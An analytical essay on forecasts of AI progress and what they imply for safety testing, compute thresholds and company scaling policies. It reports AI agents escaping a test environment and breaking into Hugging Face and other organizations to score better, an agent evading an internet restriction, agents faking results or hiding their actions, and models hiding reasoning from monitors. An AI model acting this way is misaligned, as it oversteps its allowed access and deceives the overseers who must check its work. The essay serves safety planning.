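| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, March 2026 | About a 10% chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2026 | No human contribution to ideas or their execution |
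| Cotra, as Greenblatt reports | Median of early 2030 for parity in AI research | Her definition differs slightly from his |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, median of early 2031 | Governments take no aggressive action to slow AI |
| Todd, spring 2026 | Something like AGI in three to four years, or in one to two | The first if existing trends continue, the second if they accelerate |
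| AI Futures Project's model, as Todd reports | About two years until AI progress takes off | Starts when AI speeds up progress about 1.2 times, and uses Kokotajlo's median settings |

Todd's first figure doesn't depend on any acceleration, so a forecaster who expects AGI much later than 2030 usually has to expect some current trend to slow. Greenblatt's medians show how the possibility of a plateau affects such a forecast. He thinks AI will probably overtake the best human experts about 1.75 years after AI research reaches parity, but his median dates for the two events are about 3.5 years apart.

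The difference arises because either stage might take a very long time. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of stalling and taking ten. The median for each stage is one year. But the chance that neither stalls is only 36% (0.6²), so the median total is eleven years. A forecaster can therefore think a plateau is unlikely at any particular stage and still give a late date, because one could occur at any of several stages.

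## What each answer implies for safety planning

AI companies and governments have to plan for new models before anyone knows which of the three views is right. They must decide when to test a model, what conditions to set for its release, which research to fund, and how large a safety margin to leave between a model's measured ability and the level at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough.

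### How a planner would act on each view

A planner who holds the plateau view expects next year's model to handle unfamiliar tasks about as well as this year's, so she would see little reason to repeat broad ability tests every few months. Instead, she would retest a system whenever it got new tools, permissions or kinds of work. She could keep narrow safety margins for dangers that require original thinking. She would approve releases one use at a time. For example, she might let an insurer use Birch, the hypothetical claims agent, to fill in forms but not to pay claims.

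A safety planner's research priorities would depend on what she expected after the plateau. Ruthenis thought somebody would eventually find a different approach to AI, with fatal results. A planner who agreed with him would fund theory that doesn't depend on how language models work, and would treat the plateau as time to prepare. A planner who disagreed could spend most of her money on making existing systems reliable.

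On the sufficiency view, the danger is greatest in the areas where companies train their models hardest. The planner would test after every large round of post-training, even if the base model hadn't changed, and would concentrate on programming, computer security and AI research. She would want wider safety margins in those areas than elsewhere. Her release rules would have to cover use inside the company, because a model that speeds up AI research may have its largest effect before any customer uses it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round of development leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next one. The planner would also fund research on measuring this speed-up and on supervising large numbers of fast agents that have mediocre judgement.

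A planner who holds the continued-growth view expects new abilities in areas nobody trained for. She would start testing during pretraining, include tasks that no company could have trained its models on, and leave a safety margin wide enough for a sudden jump in ability. She would also fund research on how people can check work they could not have done themselves.

She would also release models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the American government asked the company to limit the first version to trusted partners while officials assessed it, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Britain's AI Security Institute had needed only hours to find general ways round the model's cyber safeguards, a problem OpenAI says it addressed before the public release.

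### Risks that grow with length and access

Some risks grow even if general ability doesn't. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action in every 100,000 steps. A single copy that takes 50 steps a day would do this about once every five and a half years. If a company runs 1,000 copies that each take 1,000 steps a day, it should expect ten harmful actions a day from the same model.

An AI system's access affects how much harm each of its actions does. If a chatbot wrongly advises paying a claim twice, a clerk may notice before the money is sent, but if Birch makes the same mistake and has permission to make payments, the money is gone. Longer runs also give an agent more time to build on a mistake before anyone checks its work.

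In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported an autonomous attack on its systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* identifies the attackers as OpenAI models taking a computer-security test in a supposedly isolated environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI took several days to realize what had happened. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several of its models had entered the systems of three organizations, starting in April.

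thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing. Three breaches in that many runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 tests would have only about a 2% chance of seeing a breach. The runs were not all alike, so the rate is rough, but it shows how a model can behave perfectly in a test of ordinary size and still cause an incident once a company uses it widely.

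The models in these incidents also needed considerable skill in computer security, so run length and access don't fully explain what happened. That skill is consistent with any of the three views, because programs can check many security tasks, which lets developers train models heavily on them.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents faked results or hid what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models and examine their training data to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the agent would have gone further in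 other circumstances.

Both companies responded by pausing some reinforcement learning. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment. Later that month, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

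Pausing reinforcement learning makes sense if the training encourages the behaviour, as it might if agents are rewarded for passing a test by any means. But pausing training does nothing about agents that are already running. The September pause was broader because it also covered tool use.

### How much can change between tests

The most a company's models can improve between two tests is roughly

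hidden gain = yearly rise × years between tests + any sudden step.

Anthropic's capability index was rising by 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above that trend. METR later estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The table applies that multiple to the 13.6-point trend and shows the hidden gain in points.

| Time between tests | Old pace | 1.9 times the old pace | Faster pace and a step of 5.8 |
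|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.9 | 18.7 |

Suppose a company tests every six months and leaves a margin of 7 points, which is just enough at the old pace. At the faster pace, it would have to test about every three months. A step of 5.8 points would leave only 1.2 points, which ordinary growth at the faster pace would use up in 17 days. Few companies could repeat a full set of tests every 17 days, so it makes more sense to test every new model before anyone relies on it, regardless of the schedule.

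If Naam's rule of thumb for the public index also holds for Anthropic's, a gain of 12.9 points means models can complete tasks about six times as long. This assumes the pace stays constant. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its understanding had changed several times.

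Testing also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, long enough for a company at the faster pace to gain another 5.5 points. Anthropic's risk reports describe the company as it was up to a month before publication, which can add about 2 more points. A planner has to include these delays in the margin.

More frequent testing helps little if the tests are too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* notes that only five of the 228 tasks METR was using in the spring would take a person at least 16 hours. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also reached their limits, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

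A small gain can also matter a lot if a model is just short of being able to finish a cyberattack by itself. The security company Palo Alto Networks judged that the leading models of spring 2026 were about 50% more efficient at coding than their predecessors, and thought this was enough to turn an assistant into an autonomous operator. The company has a reason to stress the danger because it sells protection against such attacks, but its point about small gains is sound.

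### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

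The Act's computation total includes pretraining, fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data and other work before release that is meant to improve the model, so reinforcement learning counts. But reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while adding little to the total. Ord illustrated this by supposing that it added 1% to o1's pretraining computation and 10% to o3's. If pretraining used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 9.09 × 10²⁴ with the 1% addition and 9.9 × 10²⁴ with the 10% addition, both below the Act's threshold.

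Total training computation becomes more informative as reinforcement learning's share of it grows. If pretraining and reinforcement learning each use one unit of computation, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times.

The training compute count excludes inference compute unless developers use it to prepare the model, for instance by generating training data. But o1's scores rose steeply when it thought for longer, with no further training. A better training method can also produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

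The rule does little to distinguish between leading models. If Greenblatt's guess about Claude Mythos Preview is right, its training used about 100 times the threshold. The rule can identify which developers need close attention, but not which of their models is the most dangerous. It is still practical because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test.

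How well the rule works therefore depends partly on which view is right. Training computation will remain a useful guide if larger pretraining runs keep producing more general ability, but a poor one if most gains come from post-training and longer thinking.

Ord argued in October 2025 that progress increasingly depended on inference, and that this would change how AI companies deploy models and how governments regulate them. If a model needs to think for a long time to perform at its best, what it can do depends on the user's budget. Someone with $1 million a day could run a million tasks at $1 each, but only 100 at $10,000 each. If a model is dangerous only when run at $10,000 a task, few people can misuse it at first, and anyone who steals it still needs a great deal of computing power.

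That protection may not last. Computation usually gets cheaper, and developers can train later models to reach the same answers with less thinking. Part of Ord's argument is also out of date, because he thought growth in pretraining had stalled, and developers have probably expanded pretraining since.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Testers can seriously underestimate a model if they give it too little time or poor tools. GPT-4 scored far higher on METR's agent tasks with a better set-up, as did GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A company that had tested either model only with the weaker set-up would have left too small a safety margin.

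Testers can reduce this error by trying several budgets. Suppose an agent completes 20% of dangerous tasks when it can spend $1 on each, 35% at $10 and 50% at $100. The score rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase, so the testers should plan for about 65% at $1,000. They should also give the agent the best available tools, let it make repeated attempts, and train it briefly on similar tasks to see whether practice brings out more ability.

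If models get better at reasoning without writing it down, checks that rely on reading their reasoning become less effective. This is a particular problem for Anthropic because, as thezvi explains, much of its August safety argument assumes that its models are bad at concealed reasoning.

### How the companies' rules have changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The fourfold trigger covered larger models and the three-month trigger covered better post-training and tools, so the policy did not assume that progress would come from only one of them. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI previewed o1, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but now required the other tests only after six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Models improved quickly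 afterwards, so this seems to have been a bad time to relax the rule.

The February 2026 version relies on regular risk reports, the first two of which came six months apart. Anthropic also weakened an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet the 2026 policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

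The second route suits the sufficiency view much better, because it can apply before any model can do a researcher's whole job. But it is harder to judge, since the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by its staff or models. It also plans more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

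OpenAI's rules give each dangerous ability a level, and its experience with computer security shows how little time can pass between levels. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first release at the High level as a precaution, according to the model's system card. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. If OpenAI had allowed a year to prepare the stronger safeguards, they would have been about five months late.

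### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its review of the first report, from February 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR reached its conclusion with the help of later evidence, including its own tests.

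The August report raised the same issue more urgently. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

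METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models should cross an early-warning threshold well before they become dangerous. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

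No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even METR's autumn estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A safer rule would require action once the upper end of the interval passes 2, but it would cause more false alarms.

The choice of measure also matters, because planners who watch only a general index could miss a large gain in the skill that concerns them most. One of the July models, code-named Model 2, was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress by thezvi's estimate. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, while Claude Mythos 5 had scored 50.3%.

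By November, METR had published its wider assessment, and Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

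Acting on forecasts makes sense because benchmark results arrive late. By the time a trend is clearly steeper, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results, and Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment.

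In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a report on the speed of Anthropic's progress and its position under its own policy would come within weeks. The filing also included a promise of further reports. Two days after the filing appeared, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met the threshold.

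Amodei announced new measures on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop more capable ones. He also wanted Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. An eleven-week assessment like METR's would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

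Tech Trenches objects that no outsider had seen the original date for the pretraining run, so nobody can confirm the delay. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. But Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

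This is a general problem with rules that companies write and enforce themselves. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that governments, academics and the public should help set the thresholds. thezvi expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. Such discretion may lead to good decisions for a while, but outsiders can't plan around it.

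Amodei has proposed laws that would require independent audits of risk reports and give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports both ideas but thinks a careless company could still write an uninformative report. He also reports that evaluators have not received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

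### Comparing the two mistakes

Some precautions make sense on all three views. A company can test each model before staff use it widely, give agents only the permissions they need, keep records of what they do and let outsiders investigate serious incidents. These measures guard against new abilities, but they would be worth having even if ability stopped rising, because agents would still be given longer tasks and used in more places. Measuring how much AI speeds up research is also useful, since the result would help show which view to plan for.

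More burdensome precautions, such as delaying a model for months, are justified only if there is a real chance of a jump. If a company delays a model because it expects a jump and none comes, it loses time and money. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A delay also keeps other people from benefiting from the model. Palo Alto Networks found that three weeks of analysis with the new models matched a year of manual security testing, so a delay can leave software flaws unrepaired.

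If a company plans for a plateau and a jump comes, it may have a model that its safeguards can't contain. It may not be able to catch up quickly, since the Center for AI Safety thinks that building security that can reliably contain AI will probably take years. Some of the damage may also be permanent, because the company can't recover a model once thieves have copied it. Planning for a jump that doesn't come is easier to correct, since the company can relax a restriction in an afternoon.

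A simple calculation shows how unequal the two mistakes might be. Suppose a precaution costs C, a jump has a probability p, and the precaution would prevent harm worth L if the jump came. The precaution is worthwhile if

p × L > C.

If a precaution causes a six-week delay, and the company would accept a two-year (104-week) delay to avoid the harm from a jump in intelligence, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a jump is above 6/104, or about 6%. If the precaution would prevent only half the harm, the threshold is about 12%. Even someone who thinks a plateau is likely might give a jump a higher probability than that.

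But nobody knows the value of L, and a large enough guess could justify almost any precaution. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Expecting a jump may encourage a company to speed up in the hope of getting there first. Amodei himself opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI before democracies do.

Planners preoccupied with a future jump may also neglect the models people already use. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public that month.
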